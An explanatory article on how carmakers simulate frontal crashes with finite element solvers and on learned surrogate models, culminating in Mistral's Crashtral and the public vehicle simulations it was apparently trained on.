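# Crashtral, Mistral's AI model for vehicle crash simulation

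## How carmakers simulate crashes, and why it is slow

On 3 December 2026 the French AI company Mistral announced Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, a neural network that predicts how a whole vehicle deforms in a frontal crash. Mistral claims that the model achieves millimetre-scale accuracy in seconds, whereas a conventional simulation normally takes a computing cluster hours. Accuracy here means how closely the prediction matches the conventional simulation, not a physical crash test.

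### Crash tests and crash simulations

Engineers test how a design behaves in a crash by wrecking a prototype or by simulating the crash on a computer. The physical test is the final reference, but each one destroys a prototype, and Mistral describes a development process with thousands of small changes to geometry and materials, far too many to build. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 statement by Toyota that it ran more than 1,600 crash tests a year, at about $30,000 and 11 working days each. That is about $48 million a year.

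The simulations use the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes their motion and deformation step by step. Carmakers use simulation to guide design decisions, and physical tests to certify cars and check the simulations, according to *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the carmaker SEAT and the testing firm IDIADA. BMW Group runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has accumulated more than a petabyte of results.

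Simulation is also starting to be used in official testing. Elrefaie and colleagues mention a procedure, reported by BMW, in which officially recognised simulations replace selected physical tests. A draft of Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2024), the frontal-crash rules of the European safety rating programme, lists virtual tests at 35 and 56 km/h alongside physical sled tests.

All this takes time. Johannes Brandstetter, who heads Mistral's AI work for engineering, estimates that crash simulation fills roughly 30% of the time between a car's first design and its production, as Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, reports. On a three-year programme that would be about eleven months. (It is a vendor's estimate of the problem the vendor wants to solve.)

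### One simulation, step by step

To simulate a crash, engineers first divide the digital model of the car into a mesh of small elements, whose corners are called nodes. The elements form parts, such as a door skin or a bracket, and connectors (welds, bolts, joints and adhesives) hold the parts together. Most of a car body is sheet metal, so most elements are shells, which are flat and store the thickness of the sheet as a number. The public model of a 2007 Chevrolet Silverado pickup that Elrefaie and colleagues used has 719 parts, 979,490 nodes and 7,136 spot welds. About 94% of its elements are shells, typically 10 mm along an edge. Mistral says production meshes have over 20 million nodes. Analysts use a fine mesh in the front crumple zone and a coarse one at the rear. Deciding how fine to make each area takes a good deal of manual effort and can introduce errors, according to *Automotive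 Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025).

Every part also needs a material law, a rule that gives the stress in the material (force per unit of area) for a given strain (stretch relative to the original length). Steel springs back after a light load, but stress beyond its yield strength deforms it permanently, and this crumpling absorbs the energy of the crash. In one simulation of a Toyota Yaris hitting a rigid wall at 56 km/h, the car lost about 96% of its kinetic energy.

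The solver, the program that runs the simulation, also has to handle contact between surfaces. The radiator does not touch the engine before the impact, but may be jammed against it a few hundredths of a second later, and a rail that crumples into folds presses on its own walls. The mesh records which elements share nodes, but not which surfaces will collide, so the solver has to keep searching for touching surfaces and apply forces that stop them passing through each other.

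With these ingredients the motion of the car follows from Newton's second law, written for all the nodes at once. Elrefaie and colleagues give it, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$\mathbf{M}\ddot{\mathbf{u}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{int}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{cont}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{ext}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ holds the displacement of every node and $\ddot{\mathbf{u}}$ its acceleration, $\mathbf{M}$ holds the masses, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{int}}$ is the resistance of the deforming material, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{cont}}$ comes from contact, and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{ext}}$ is any load from outside.

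The solver works through this equation in a loop, which Rodriguez Soler and Marti, in *The Stable Time Increment*, set out in detail. From the current positions it computes the strains, from the strains the stresses, and from the stresses and contacts the force on each node. Force divided by mass gives the acceleration $\mathbf{a}_i$ at step $i$. The solver then moves everything forward by a short time $\Delta t$:

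$$\mathbf{v}_{i+1/2} = \mathbf{v}_{i-1/2} + \Delta t\,\mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \mathbf{u}_{i+1} = \mathbf{u}_i + \Delta t\,\mathbf{v}_{i+1/2}$$

and begins again from the new positions. (The half steps mean only that the velocities $\mathbf{v}$ sit midway in time between the positions.) Because the solver lumps the mass at the nodes, each update is a simple division and not a system of a million simultaneous equations. Engineers call this explicit integration. It copes well with folding metal and sudden contact, which older implicit solvers, the kind that do solve a large system at each step, struggled with.

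The price is a very short time step. A disturbance travels through metal at the speed of sound in that metal. If it could cross more than one element in a single step, it would miss nodes that it ought to set moving, which is how Altair, the maker of the crash solver Radioss, explains the limit. The step can therefore be no longer than about

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{L}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{E/\rho}$$

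with $L$ the size of the element, $c$ the speed of sound, $E$ the stiffness of the material and $\rho$ its density. A step beyond the limit ruins the answer altogether. When Rodriguez Soler and Marti simulated a weight on a spring with a step just 5% too long, the error grew exponentially.

Their worked example uses steel elements of 5 mm. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 m/s, so

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{0.005\ \text{m}}{5000\ \text{m/s}} = 10^{-6}\ \text{s}$$

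or one microsecond. A frontal crash lasts roughly 100 milliseconds, which makes 100,000 steps. For a mesh of a million elements that is 100 billion element updates, each with its own strains, stresses and forces, and for twenty million elements it is two trillion. The steps have to run in order, too, since each one begins from the positions the last one produced. Extra processors can share out the elements within a step, but they cannot start on step 50,000 early.

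One small element is enough to slow down the simulation of the whole car. By default, Altair's Radioss calculates the time-step limit for every element in every cycle, takes the smallest, and multiplies it by 0.9 for safety, which would turn the 100,000 steps of the example into about 111,000. Elements that crumple get shorter during the run and can reduce the time step further. Halving the edge length of the elements in a sheet of metal therefore means eight times the work, because there are four times as many elements and twice as many steps.

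Engineers can shorten the run with mass scaling, which means making the smallest elements denser in the model. Making an element 100 times denser slows sound in it tenfold and allows a time step ten times longer, but it also adds weight that the real car does not have. Engineers have to test how far they can lengthen the step. Elrefaie and colleagues ran the same Yaris crash with target steps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 microsecond, and the runs took 448, 97 and 48 minutes. At 1 microsecond, the peak internal energy, which is the energy that goes into deforming the structure, was 27% above the value from LS-DYNA, the industry's standard commercial solver, compared with 6% at 0.5 microseconds. However, the peak force on the wall was closest to the LS-DYNA value in the 1-microsecond run, so anyone who checked only that force would have chosen the worst of the three settings.

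### What one run costs

Published run times vary a lot, mostly because the meshes and computers differ. The three public vehicle models in *CarCrashNet* give an idea of the lower end of the range. Elrefaie and colleagues ran them in OpenRadioss, the open-source version of Radioss.

| | Dodge Neon | Toyota Yaris (coarse mesh) | Chevrolet Silverado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 336 | 919 | 719 |
| Nodes | 283,859 | 393,164 | 979,490 |
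| Spot welds | 4,197 | 5,656 | 7,136 |
| Median shell edge | 12.1 mm | 15.7 mm | 10.4 mm |
| Processor cores per run | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Hours per run | 1.49 | 1.42 | 2.33 |
| Core-hours per run | 95 | 91 | 298 |

A core-hour, the fairest unit for comparison, is one processor core working for one hour. Nabian and colleagues quote more than 15 hours on a 16-CPU cluster for a full-vehicle crash, or about 240 core-hours if each CPU counts as one core. DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* gives 10 to 12 hours for a frontal crash at 56 km/h. The simulations behind Crashtral fall in the same range, at about 218 core-hours each. Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, reports a total of about 12 million core-hours for 55,049 runs.

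Industrial runs can take much more computation. Mistral says they take hours on hundreds or thousands of cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. A 24-hour run on 1,000 cores would use 24,000 core-hours, eighty times the Silverado figure. The public models that researchers use to train and test their methods are small by that standard.

Even with this much computation, the result is an approximation. For the Yaris at 56 km/h, Elrefaie and colleagues got a peak wall force of 630 kilonewtons from a detailed OpenRadioss model and 588 from a coarser LS-DYNA model, compared with about 550 in published physical tests. The simulated impacts were also too short, lasting around 80 milliseconds instead of roughly 100. The two solvers produced similar overall shapes for the crushed front end. A neural network that copied such a simulation perfectly would also reproduce its errors.

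### Why small design changes matter

Engineers cannot interpolate between a handful of simulated designs, because crashes are not smooth. During a collision, Dotson writes, materials buckle, fold, touch and fracture, and each of these events can affect what happens elsewhere in the vehicle.

When a long hollow rail is loaded from its end, the force it carries rises until one of its walls buckles, then drops as a fold forms. The position of the first fold influences where the next one forms, and it depends on small details such as the thickness of the sheet. Bending stiffness grows with the cube of thickness, so a sheet 10% thicker is about 33% stiffer. A slightly thicker panel may shift the fold by a few centimetres, or make the rail bend sideways, which absorbs much less energy than crushing along its length. Contact also causes sudden changes, because force starts to flow along a new path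 once the folded rail meets the engine. Fracture removes a path when a spot weld tears, and the neighbouring welds then have to carry its load.

This is why Elrefaie and colleagues list millimetres of sheet thickness, spot weld placement and rail stiffness among the small decisions that can change how far the structure pushes into the cabin and how hard the car decelerates. It is also why engineers still run the full simulation for each variant, and why the task is hard for any faster method.

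### The measures

Displacement is how far a node has moved from its starting point. A learned model's displacement error is the distance between where the model puts a node and where the reference simulation puts it, averaged over nodes and given in millimetres. Large regions of the vehicle that hardly deform can dominate this average and hide errors in the few places that determine the outcome of the crash, a weakness that Elrefaie and colleagues acknowledge for their own results.

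Plastic strain is the permanent deformation that remains in the material after the load is gone. A value of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a 10% stretch. Von Mises stress condenses the stresses in different directions into a single number, so that engineers can compare it with the yield strength from a simple pull test. For a thin sheet with principal stresses $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ (the stresses along the two directions in which the sheet feels no shear) it is

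$$\sigma_{\text{vM}} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_1\sigma_2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

and when it reaches the yield strength the metal begins to deform for good.

The remaining measures concern the people inside. Velocity change is the total change in the car's speed over the crash. Against a rigid wall at 56 km/h, it is slightly more than 56 km/h because the car bounces back a little. Peak deceleration is the fastest rate at which the car slows down, usually given in multiples of gravity (g). Raw acceleration signals are full of short spikes, so the peak depends on the smoothing method. *Mistral Crashtral* (Schock, 2026) labels this measure "5 ms" in Mistral's results, which probably means the peak is taken over a five-millisecond window rather than at a single instant.

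A single peak is a poor guide to injury, since an occupant does not decelerate in lockstep with the car. The occupant load criterion, or OLC, deals with this by imagining an ideally restrained passenger. In the definition in Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026), the passenger first keeps moving at the original speed while the car slows down around them, until they have travelled 65 mm relative to the car. From there a perfect restraint brakes them at a constant rate over a further 235 mm, so that after 300 mm in total they move at the same speed as the car. That constant rate is the OLC. If $V(t)$ is the speed of the car and $V_0$ its speed at impact, three equations fix the three unknowns, $t_1$, $t_2$ and OLC:

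$$\int_0^{t_1} (V_0 - V)\,dt = 0.065\ \text{m}$$

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} \big(V_0 - \text{OLC}\,(t - t_1) - V\big)\,dt = 0.235\ \text{m}$$

$$V_0 - \text{OLC}\,(t_2 - t_1) = V(t_2)$$

Dividing by 9.81 m/s² converts the result to g.

Suppose a car hits a wall at 56.3 km/h and slows at a constant rate, stopping as its front end crushes by 60 cm. The car decelerates at about 21 g. The imaginary passenger moves freely for the first 25 milliseconds, covering almost 40 cm of road, and then has about 50 cm left to stop, which takes nearly 25 g. Because the passenger starts slowing later than the car, they have to brake harder. A car that does more of its braking early in the crash therefore has a lower OLC than one that does most of it at the end. Euro NCAP also applies the measure to the trolley that carries its crash barrier. In *Compatibility Assessment* (Ellway, 2020), the trolley's OLC penalty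 starts at 25 g and reaches its maximum at 40 g.

### Learning from simulations

A surrogate model quickly approximates the results of a slow simulation without solving the equations of motion. Engineers run the solver many times, then train the model to predict the results from the inputs. According to Nabian and colleagues, the trained model can make a prediction in milliseconds to seconds. The slow simulations still have to be run beforehand to produce the training data, and the 825 full-vehicle runs in *CarCrashNet* alone took 91,648 core-hours. A solver applies the same physics to unfamiliar designs as to familiar ones, but Nabian and colleagues rate the flexibility of learned models outside their training data as low.

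Most recent surrogates, including earlier ones for crashes, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters to reduce the error on known examples. Crashtral is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens, which in a chatbot are words or pieces of words. Its central operation, attention, updates each token using information from all the others. This suits crashes, because a blow to the bumper can buckle a rail a metre away. But attention compares every pair of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Treating each of a million mesh nodes as a token would create a trillion pairs, while ten thousand tokens would create a hundred million. A transformer for whole cars therefore has to group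 the mesh into far fewer units or avoid comparing every pair.

Developers often train such networks in two stages. The first and longer stage, pretraining, uses a broad collection of examples, which for Crashtral were simulated crashes of eight different vehicles. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses data from one particular task, such as a new car. A model built to serve many tasks in this way is called a foundation model, and using it on a new vehicle without fine-tuning is called zero-shot use. Fine-tuning is attractive to carmakers if it works with only a few new simulations, because each one still takes hundreds or thousands of core-hours.

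## Learned crash models from 2025 to November 2026

For years, learned crash models covered single components or worked inside a conventional solver. A network from March 2025 predicted how far a B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, moves into the cabin in a side crash, with an error below 1%. Other researchers replaced large regions of the mesh with neural networks while the solver computed the rest. In October 2025, Nabian and colleagues from NVIDIA and General Motors predicted the motion of a whole vehicle structure with a network alone, to their knowledge for the first time.

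### The first whole-body model

They used a body-in-white, the bare welded shell of a car, simplified from a public model to about 400,000 nodes and more than 200 components. They simulated 150 frontal impacts against a rigid barrier at 56 km/h, each time varying the thicknesses of 33 front-end parts by up to 20% from their normal values. Elrefaie and colleagues object that this is a much easier problem than a full vehicle, which also has doors, an interior, suspension and wheels.

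With the simplification, each simulation took only about 10 minutes. Training took 8,000 passes through the data at around 110 seconds per pass on eight NVIDIA H100 processors, or roughly ten days. Such a surrogate saves elapsed time only after well over a thousand predictions, so it makes more sense for vehicles that take hours to simulate.

Nabian and colleagues compared two kinds of network. The first, MeshGraphNet, is a graph network in which each mesh node repeatedly exchanges learned messages with its neighbours and uses them to update its state. Information travels one edge per round. The model runs 15 rounds in a single pass, so information travels about 15 cm on a mesh with 10 mm edges. That is enough for local bending but not for an impact that travels from the bumper to the cabin floor.

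The second, Transolver, ignores the connections in the mesh. It assigns every node, by degrees, to a small number of learned groups called slices, averages each slice into one token, applies attention to the tokens and spreads the result back over the nodes. If $w_{ij}$ is the degree to which node $i$, with features $\mathbf{x}_i$, belongs to slice $j$, the token and the updated node are

$$\mathbf{z}_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{z}'_j$$

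where $\mathbf{z}'_j$ is the token after attention. With 128 slices, attention compares about 16,000 pairs instead of 160 billion.

A crash model also has to predict motion over time, and Nabian and colleagues tried three ways to do this. In the time-conditional scheme, the network receives the undeformed vehicle and a time, say 40 milliseconds, and directly predicts the vehicle's shape at that time. Errors cannot build up because no prediction depends on an earlier one, but nothing forces the shape at 40 milliseconds to follow from the shape at 35.

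The other two schemes are autoregressive, which means that the network predicts each frame from the ones before it, as a solver does. In one-step training, the network always starts from a correct frame of the simulation. In use it starts from its own last prediction, which is slightly wrong, so its inputs soon include shapes unlike any in its training data and the errors grow. Rollout training avoids this mismatch because the network also predicts the whole sequence from its own outputs during training. The network learns to correct its errors, but training takes a lot of computation because each error has to be traced back through every earlier step. To reduce the computation, Nabian and colleagues used only 14 of the 21 available time steps.

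One-step training clearly gave the largest errors. The time-conditional scheme was about as accurate as rollout training and varied less between test cases. Transolver was more accurate than MeshGraphNet, whose deformed surfaces also looked slightly noisy. The test set contained only seven or eight crashes, 5% of the data.

At two points in the front footwells, the predicted displacements followed the simulation closely, but the velocities were less accurate and the accelerations worse still. Nabian and colleagues suspect the training objective, which penalised only errors in displacement. Some arithmetic supports this. In the autoregressive schemes the network outputs an acceleration $\mathbf{a}_i$, and a formula much like the solver's turns it into the next position:

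$$\mathbf{x}_{i+1} = 2\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_{i-1} + \Delta t^2\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ now stands for the node's position at step $i$. If the 21 frames are evenly spread over the 120 milliseconds of the simulation, $\Delta t$ is 6 milliseconds, and an error of 1 g in the acceleration shifts the next position by just 0.35 mm. Training on displacement therefore puts little pressure on the network to get short peaks of acceleration right. In the other direction, a 1 mm error in a single frame turns into an error of almost 6 g when an engineer computes the acceleration from the positions. That is a lot for a car that decelerates at around 20 g, and the measures of occupant safety depend on deceleration. The model also did not predict stress or fracture.

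### Two designs from aerodynamics

The next two architectures came from the simulation of airflow around cars and aircraft. Adams, Ranade and colleagues (2025) argue in *GeoTransolver* that a network gradually loses the details of an object's shape if it receives the shape only at its first layer. GeoTransolver therefore summarises the geometry by collecting each point's neighbours within several radii, and every layer of Transolver-style attention uses this summary. A learned weight sets how much the summary affects each layer. Adams and colleagues tested the design mainly on airflow, but also on a bumper beam and a body-in-white.

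*SMART* (Hagnberger and Niepert, 2026) does not need a simulation mesh, which can take half an hour to generate for a new shape. It picks a fixed number of points from the surface and uses attention to condense the full shape into them. From these condensed points, it predicts the pressure or air velocity at any position. It predicts each position independently, so a user can process a large object piece by piece when memory is short.

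This is very probably the SMART that Mistral later compared with Crashtral. It predicts airflow averaged over time, which depends mainly on the outer shape, and was not designed for crashes. Crashes also depend on sheet thickness, steel grade and welds, which a cloud of surface points does not contain.

### Larger datasets: SHIFT-Crash and CarCrashNet

In April 2026 the simulation company Luminary launched SHIFT-Crash, a crash model with a public dataset of about 5,000 simulations. All use variants of one vehicle, the coarse public model of the Toyota Yaris. The variants differ in front crush zone length, cabin length, width, roof height, and the thickness and yield strength of the front rails. The speed and the obstacle are the same in every simulation. Luminary puts the model's root-mean-square error (RMSE) below 3%, according to DEVELOP3D. RMSE is the square root of the average squared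 error, so large errors count more. If the percentage is relative to node displacement, 3% is about 8.6 mm on this dataset.

Elrefaie and colleagues, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, followed in May with CarCrashNet. Its 825 full-vehicle simulations cover the Yaris (500 runs), the Dodge Neon (250) and the Chevrolet Silverado (75), all hitting a rigid wall head-on. For each vehicle, only three parameters vary: the impact speed, from 50 to 64 km/h, and the thicknesses of the front supports and the lower rails, each by up to 10% either way. The dataset also contains 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole. Unlike SHIFT-Crash, it includes the solver's force and energy histories, so other researchers can check the simulations.

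The data came with a new network, CrashSolver, which uses the way engineers organise a vehicle model. It sorts the parts into components such as bumper, rails, engine bay and pillars, and processes each component separately with local attention. A transformer then exchanges information between summaries of the components, while messages across component borders keep neighbouring pieces consistent. A decoder predicts the displacement of every node over time.

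Elrefaie and colleagues tested CrashSolver against the earlier architectures, on their own data and on SHIFT-Crash. The errors below are RMSE in millimetres.

| | SHIFT-Crash | Toyota Yaris | Dodge Neon | Chevrolet Silverado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs (approx.) | 4,100 | 400 | 200 | 56 |
| Test runs | 504 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| CrashSolver | 6.4 | 21.8 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| GeoTransolver | 7.8 | 21.8 | 34.4 | 79.2 |
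| Transolver | 6.7 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 84.0 |
| CrashSolver error relative to displacement | 2.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 17.1% |

CrashSolver has the lowest error in every column, but the margin is convincing only for the Silverado, where it beat GeoTransolver in all 15 test crashes. On the Yaris, the two differ by 0.004 mm. The SHIFT-Crash result somewhat overstates CrashSolver's accuracy, because the table shows the best of the four versions that Elrefaie and colleagues ran. The other three had errors between 6.8 and 9.3 mm, ranging from slightly to clearly worse than plain Transolver.

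The data seem to matter more than the architecture. Transolver's error was 22.6 mm on CarCrashNet's Yaris and 6.7 mm on SHIFT-Crash, which is based on the same car but has ten times as many training runs. The difference can't be attributed to the number of runs alone, because SHIFT-Crash keeps the impact speed constant, while CarCrashNet varies it enough that the fastest impacts have 64% more energy than the slowest. The Silverado has both the fewest training runs and the largest mesh, so those two effects can't be separated in its results.

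Elrefaie and colleagues changed CrashSolver's design one feature at a time, using 80 training runs of the Neon. The error stayed between 36.7 and 37.7 mm across all the variants, and wider networks were no better than narrower ones. An error of several centimetres is too large for judging structural changes of a few millimetres, even if part of it is common to similar designs and cancels out in a comparison. CarCrashNet also covers only one type of crash, with no offset, side or rear impacts.

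### Contact in a side impact

Also in May 2026, Curtosi and colleagues tested learned models on a side impact in which a SEAT car slides sideways at 33 km/h into a rigid pole 254 mm across. The setup follows Euro NCAP's pole test. They ran 200 simulations of a reduced version of the car, varying the position of the pole and seven dimensions of the sill and nearby parts, and kept 25 runs for testing. The networks use rollout training and predict the motion of about 280,000 nodes in 15 steps of 5 milliseconds.

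The study is mainly about contact, which the mesh does not record. Curtosi and colleagues added a block that searches the predicted shape for nearby surfaces at every step. For each node, the block keeps at most 32 close neighbours (16 in some versions), accounting for sheet thickness, and uses them to compute a correction. The network then applies global attention, which can spread the effect of a new contact to the rest of the car.

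They built this block into hybrid networks that pass messages along the mesh before and after the attention step. In the table, "Mesh" in a model's name means that it uses message passing, and GeoFLARE is a version of GeoTransolver with more efficient attention. The average error is the RMSE over the whole crash.

| Model | Message passing | Contact block | Average error (mm) | Survival space: mean error (mm) | Survival space: standard deviation (mm) |
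|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE | yes | yes | 3.20 | −4.2 | 10.1 |
| GeoFLARE | no | no | 3.88 | −1.3 | 10.6 |
| MeshTransolver + Contact | yes | yes | 4.13 | −3.9 | 11.7 |
| Transolver | no | no | 4.88 | −2.8 | 11.5 |
| MeshTransolver | yes | no | 13.60 | +46.0 | 15.2 |
| MeshGraphNet | yes | no | 16.23 | −5.6 | 50.5 |

Adding the contact block to MeshTransolver cuts its error from 13.60 to 4.13 mm, which Curtosi and colleagues present as the largest improvement in the study. Most of that improvement only brings MeshTransolver level with the simpler plain Transolver, which reaches 4.88 mm without a contact block. Why MeshTransolver does so badly without the block is unclear, but all the networks shared one training set-up without individual tuning, which may have suited some better than others. The best evidence that hybrids with contact handling are worth using is the smaller difference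 between GeoFLARE (3.88 mm) and MeshGeoFLARE (3.20 mm). Curtosi and colleagues also found that the networks without message passing produced rougher surfaces, which make the folds harder for an engineer to interpret.

Survival space, in the last two columns, is the distance between the inner B-pillar and the tunnel along the middle of the car, a rough measure of how much room the occupant has left. A positive error is dangerous because the model predicts more room than the simulation does. MeshTransolver without the contact block overestimates survival space by 46 mm on average. Even the best network's individual predictions scatter by about 10 mm, three times its average error over the whole structure.

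Each prediction took 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, about 350 times faster than the 15-minute simulation. Curtosi and colleagues also mention speedups of up to 20,000 times for full-scale models that take 10 to 15 hours to simulate. That figure compares a small network's prediction time on a reduced car model with the simulation time of a much larger model, so it is not a measured speedup for full-scale models. The benchmark leaves out tearing metal, and all the test designs lie within the range of the training designs.

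### Predicting the whole crash at once

The pole study still computed the crash step by step. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (Akhare, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a fourth way of handling time, one-shot prediction, in which the network outputs each node's positions at all time steps in a single pass. For 101 time steps and three coordinates, it outputs 303 numbers per node. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (July 2026) uses this set-up to compare two ways of estimating the uncertainty of predictions for a bumper beam.

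Akhare and colleagues used 135 simulations of a bumper beam and 150 of a body-in-white, apparently the same 150 as in October. On the body-in-white, one-shot prediction and rollout training were almost equally accurate over 14 steps, with mean squared errors of 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.27 × 10⁻⁴. A training pass took 6.4 seconds for one-shot prediction and 61.6 seconds for rollout training. The rollout diverged with 25 steps, and it was also unstable on the bumper beam with 50 steps. The pole study used 15 steps, which was within the range where rollouts had worked.

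The time-conditional scheme was the most accurate on the bumper beam and slightly less accurate than the best scheme on the car. This fits NVIDIA's (2026) advice to users of its crash-modelling software to choose one-shot prediction for speed and the time-conditional scheme when accuracy matters most. Neither scheme is causal, because neither computes a later shape from an earlier one. Judging by these results, this reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for designs similar to the training data.

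The other novelty was FLARE, the efficient attention in the SEAT comparison. A small set of learned tokens, here 128, collects information from all the nodes and passes it straight back, without the tokens attending to each other as they do in Transolver. Putting FLARE into GeoTransolver roughly halved attention's memory use and lowered the relative error on the car from 1.33% to 0.90%. Plain Transolver's error was 1.60%.

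These percentages appear to be relative to the nodes' coordinates, which run to several metres, and Elrefaie and colleagues warn that such figures can seem artificially small. CrashSolver's 1.5% position error on the Yaris, for instance, is 9% of the actual displacement. The test set again contained only seven or eight crashes.

Predictions of acceleration also still lagged behind those of position. In Akhare and colleagues' results for the driver's footwell, the new architecture with the better of two training algorithms reduced the mean squared error in position by 73% compared with Transolver, and the error in acceleration by 41%. These results contradict their statement that acceleration improved the most. The improvement in acceleration did not require adding velocity and acceleration to the training objective, as Nabian and colleagues had proposed in October.

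### How close they came to one model for many vehicles

None of these studies reported results for a single model across several vehicles. Nabian and Akhare used one body shell, and Curtosi used one SEAT. CarCrashNet has three vehicles, but Elrefaie and colleagues used separate training and test runs for each and list transfer between vehicle classes as future work. Luminary advertises transfer learning for SHIFT-Crash, in which the model applies what it learned from one vehicle programme to the next. The public dataset contains only variants of the Yaris, so it cannot be used to test this claim. Akhare and colleagues name a foundation model that needs few or no new simulations for a new car as a goal for later research.

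The inputs to these networks were one obstacle to a general model. CrashSolver receives the coordinates of each node, the thickness of the sheet, a component label and a part number. It does not receive the grade of steel, which never changes within each of CarCrashNet's three sets of simulations. Within one vehicle, the part number is enough to tell a mild steel panel from a high-strength rail, but part 200 of a Yaris has nothing to do with part 200 of a Silverado. A general model therefore needs a description of the material, and probably of the welds too. CrashSolver's component labels were a step towards one, since every car has a bumper and pillars.

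The other obstacle was the lack of variety in the available data. SHIFT-Crash and CarCrashNet together contain about 6,000 full-vehicle simulations, but of only three vehicles. A network trained on them can learn a lot about how rail thickness affects a crash, but very little about how cars differ from each other. Carmakers have far more varied archives but rarely share them. SEAT's vehicle model and simulations, for example, are confidential.

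### Mistral's entry

Mistral, known mainly for its language models, entered the field by buying Emmi AI, an Austrian company that developed neural networks for engineering simulation. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded Emmi, now heads this work at Mistral. The programme is called physics AI, and its networks learn from simulation results instead of text.

Emmi's best-known network, AB-UPT, was made for airflow around cars. In AB-UPT, a limited number of anchor points exchange information through attention, and any number of further points take information from the anchors without affecting them. The most compute-intensive part therefore does not grow with the number of points an engineer wants predictions for. Other researchers already treated AB-UPT as a baseline. Adams and colleagues compared GeoTransolver with it, and Hagnberger and Niepert describe SMART's link between shape and prediction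 as similar to AB-UPT's anchor attention. Crashes, which involve moving parts, contact and permanent deformation, were a new kind of problem for this line of work.

Mistral partnered with BMW for crash data. Automotive Testing Technology International describes BMW's petabyte-scale archive as a foundation for training an industrial AI model, the kind of system BMW calls a "large industry model". CarCrashNet is about 150 times smaller, at 6.65 terabytes including the bumper beams. One Silverado run's stored results take up 7.4 gigabytes, so a petabyte would hold about 135,000 such runs. BMW's runs are probably larger, so its archive probably holds fewer per petabyte.

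A carmaker's archive of past simulations may be more useful for its variety than for its size. It should cover many vehicles and many revisions of each, which the public datasets lack. Its simulations also come from real development work, where engineers change brackets, welds and materials, whereas CarCrashNet's full-vehicle runs vary only the speed and two thickness factors. However, outside researchers cannot examine confidential simulations or repeat the training, as they can with CarCrashNet.

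## The simulated crashes Crashtral was trained on

Mistral trained Crashtral on simulations of publicly downloadable vehicle models, and apparently not on a carmaker's archive. Razzaq reports that there were 55,049 full-vehicle simulations of ten vehicles, and that Mistral used 39,824 of them, covering eight vehicles, for pretraining. The vehicle models come from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis at George Mason University.

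According to Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, Mistral's technical report calls Crashtral's training set the largest crash dataset reported to date. It has about nine times as many full-vehicle runs as SHIFT-Crash and CarCrashNet combined. Carmakers may have larger datasets that they haven't reported, since BMW, at 2,000 or more virtual crashes a week, would run as many in about half a year.

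### BMW's data and the petabyte

Dotson writes that Mistral trained Crashtral on "petabyte-scale simulation data", without saying whose. BMW's archive is a little over a petabyte, so it is natural to assume that Dotson means BMW's data. But the public-vehicle simulations could reach that size on their own. The Silverado run stored in CarCrashNet takes up about 7.6 gigabytes per million nodes. At that rate, 55,049 runs on meshes of 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, the range Razzaq gives for pretraining, would fill between 0.3 and 1.1 petabytes. (This assumes that Mistral kept similarly full output. Displacement, stress and strain alone, saved every five milliseconds, would come to a few tens of terabytes.)

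Most of the other evidence suggests that the training data did not come from BMW. Faisal writes that the launch builds on Mistral's earlier work with carmakers, including a partnership with BMW in May and June 2026, but describes the training data only as 40,000 simulations of eight base designs, drawn from the set of 55,000. Auffray, in *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests*, describes a specialised foundation model that BMW itself is developing on its petabyte of simulations, with technical help from Mistral. Schock points out that BMW's press release about the partnership does not link it to Crashtral. Mistral also plans to publish Crashtral's weights in January 2027, which would be odd if the model had been trained on a carmaker's confidential designs. None of this is a denial from Mistral, but it is very unlikely that the pretraining included BMW data.

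### The ten vehicles

Razzaq does not name the ten vehicles, but calls one of them "Pickup 1", so at least two are presumably pickups. NHTSA's *Crash Simulation Vehicle Models* offers models of about a dozen vehicles, including a 1997 Dodge Caravan, a 2003 Ford Explorer, a 2010 Toyota Yaris and a 2014 Honda Accord. The Center for Collision Safety and Analysis lists others, such as a 2012 Toyota Camry. Its newer models include a 2018 Ram 1500 pickup and a 2020 Nissan Rogue, an SUV described in *Development of a 2020 SUV vehicle FE model* (Reichert, Mahadevaiah and colleagues, 2023).

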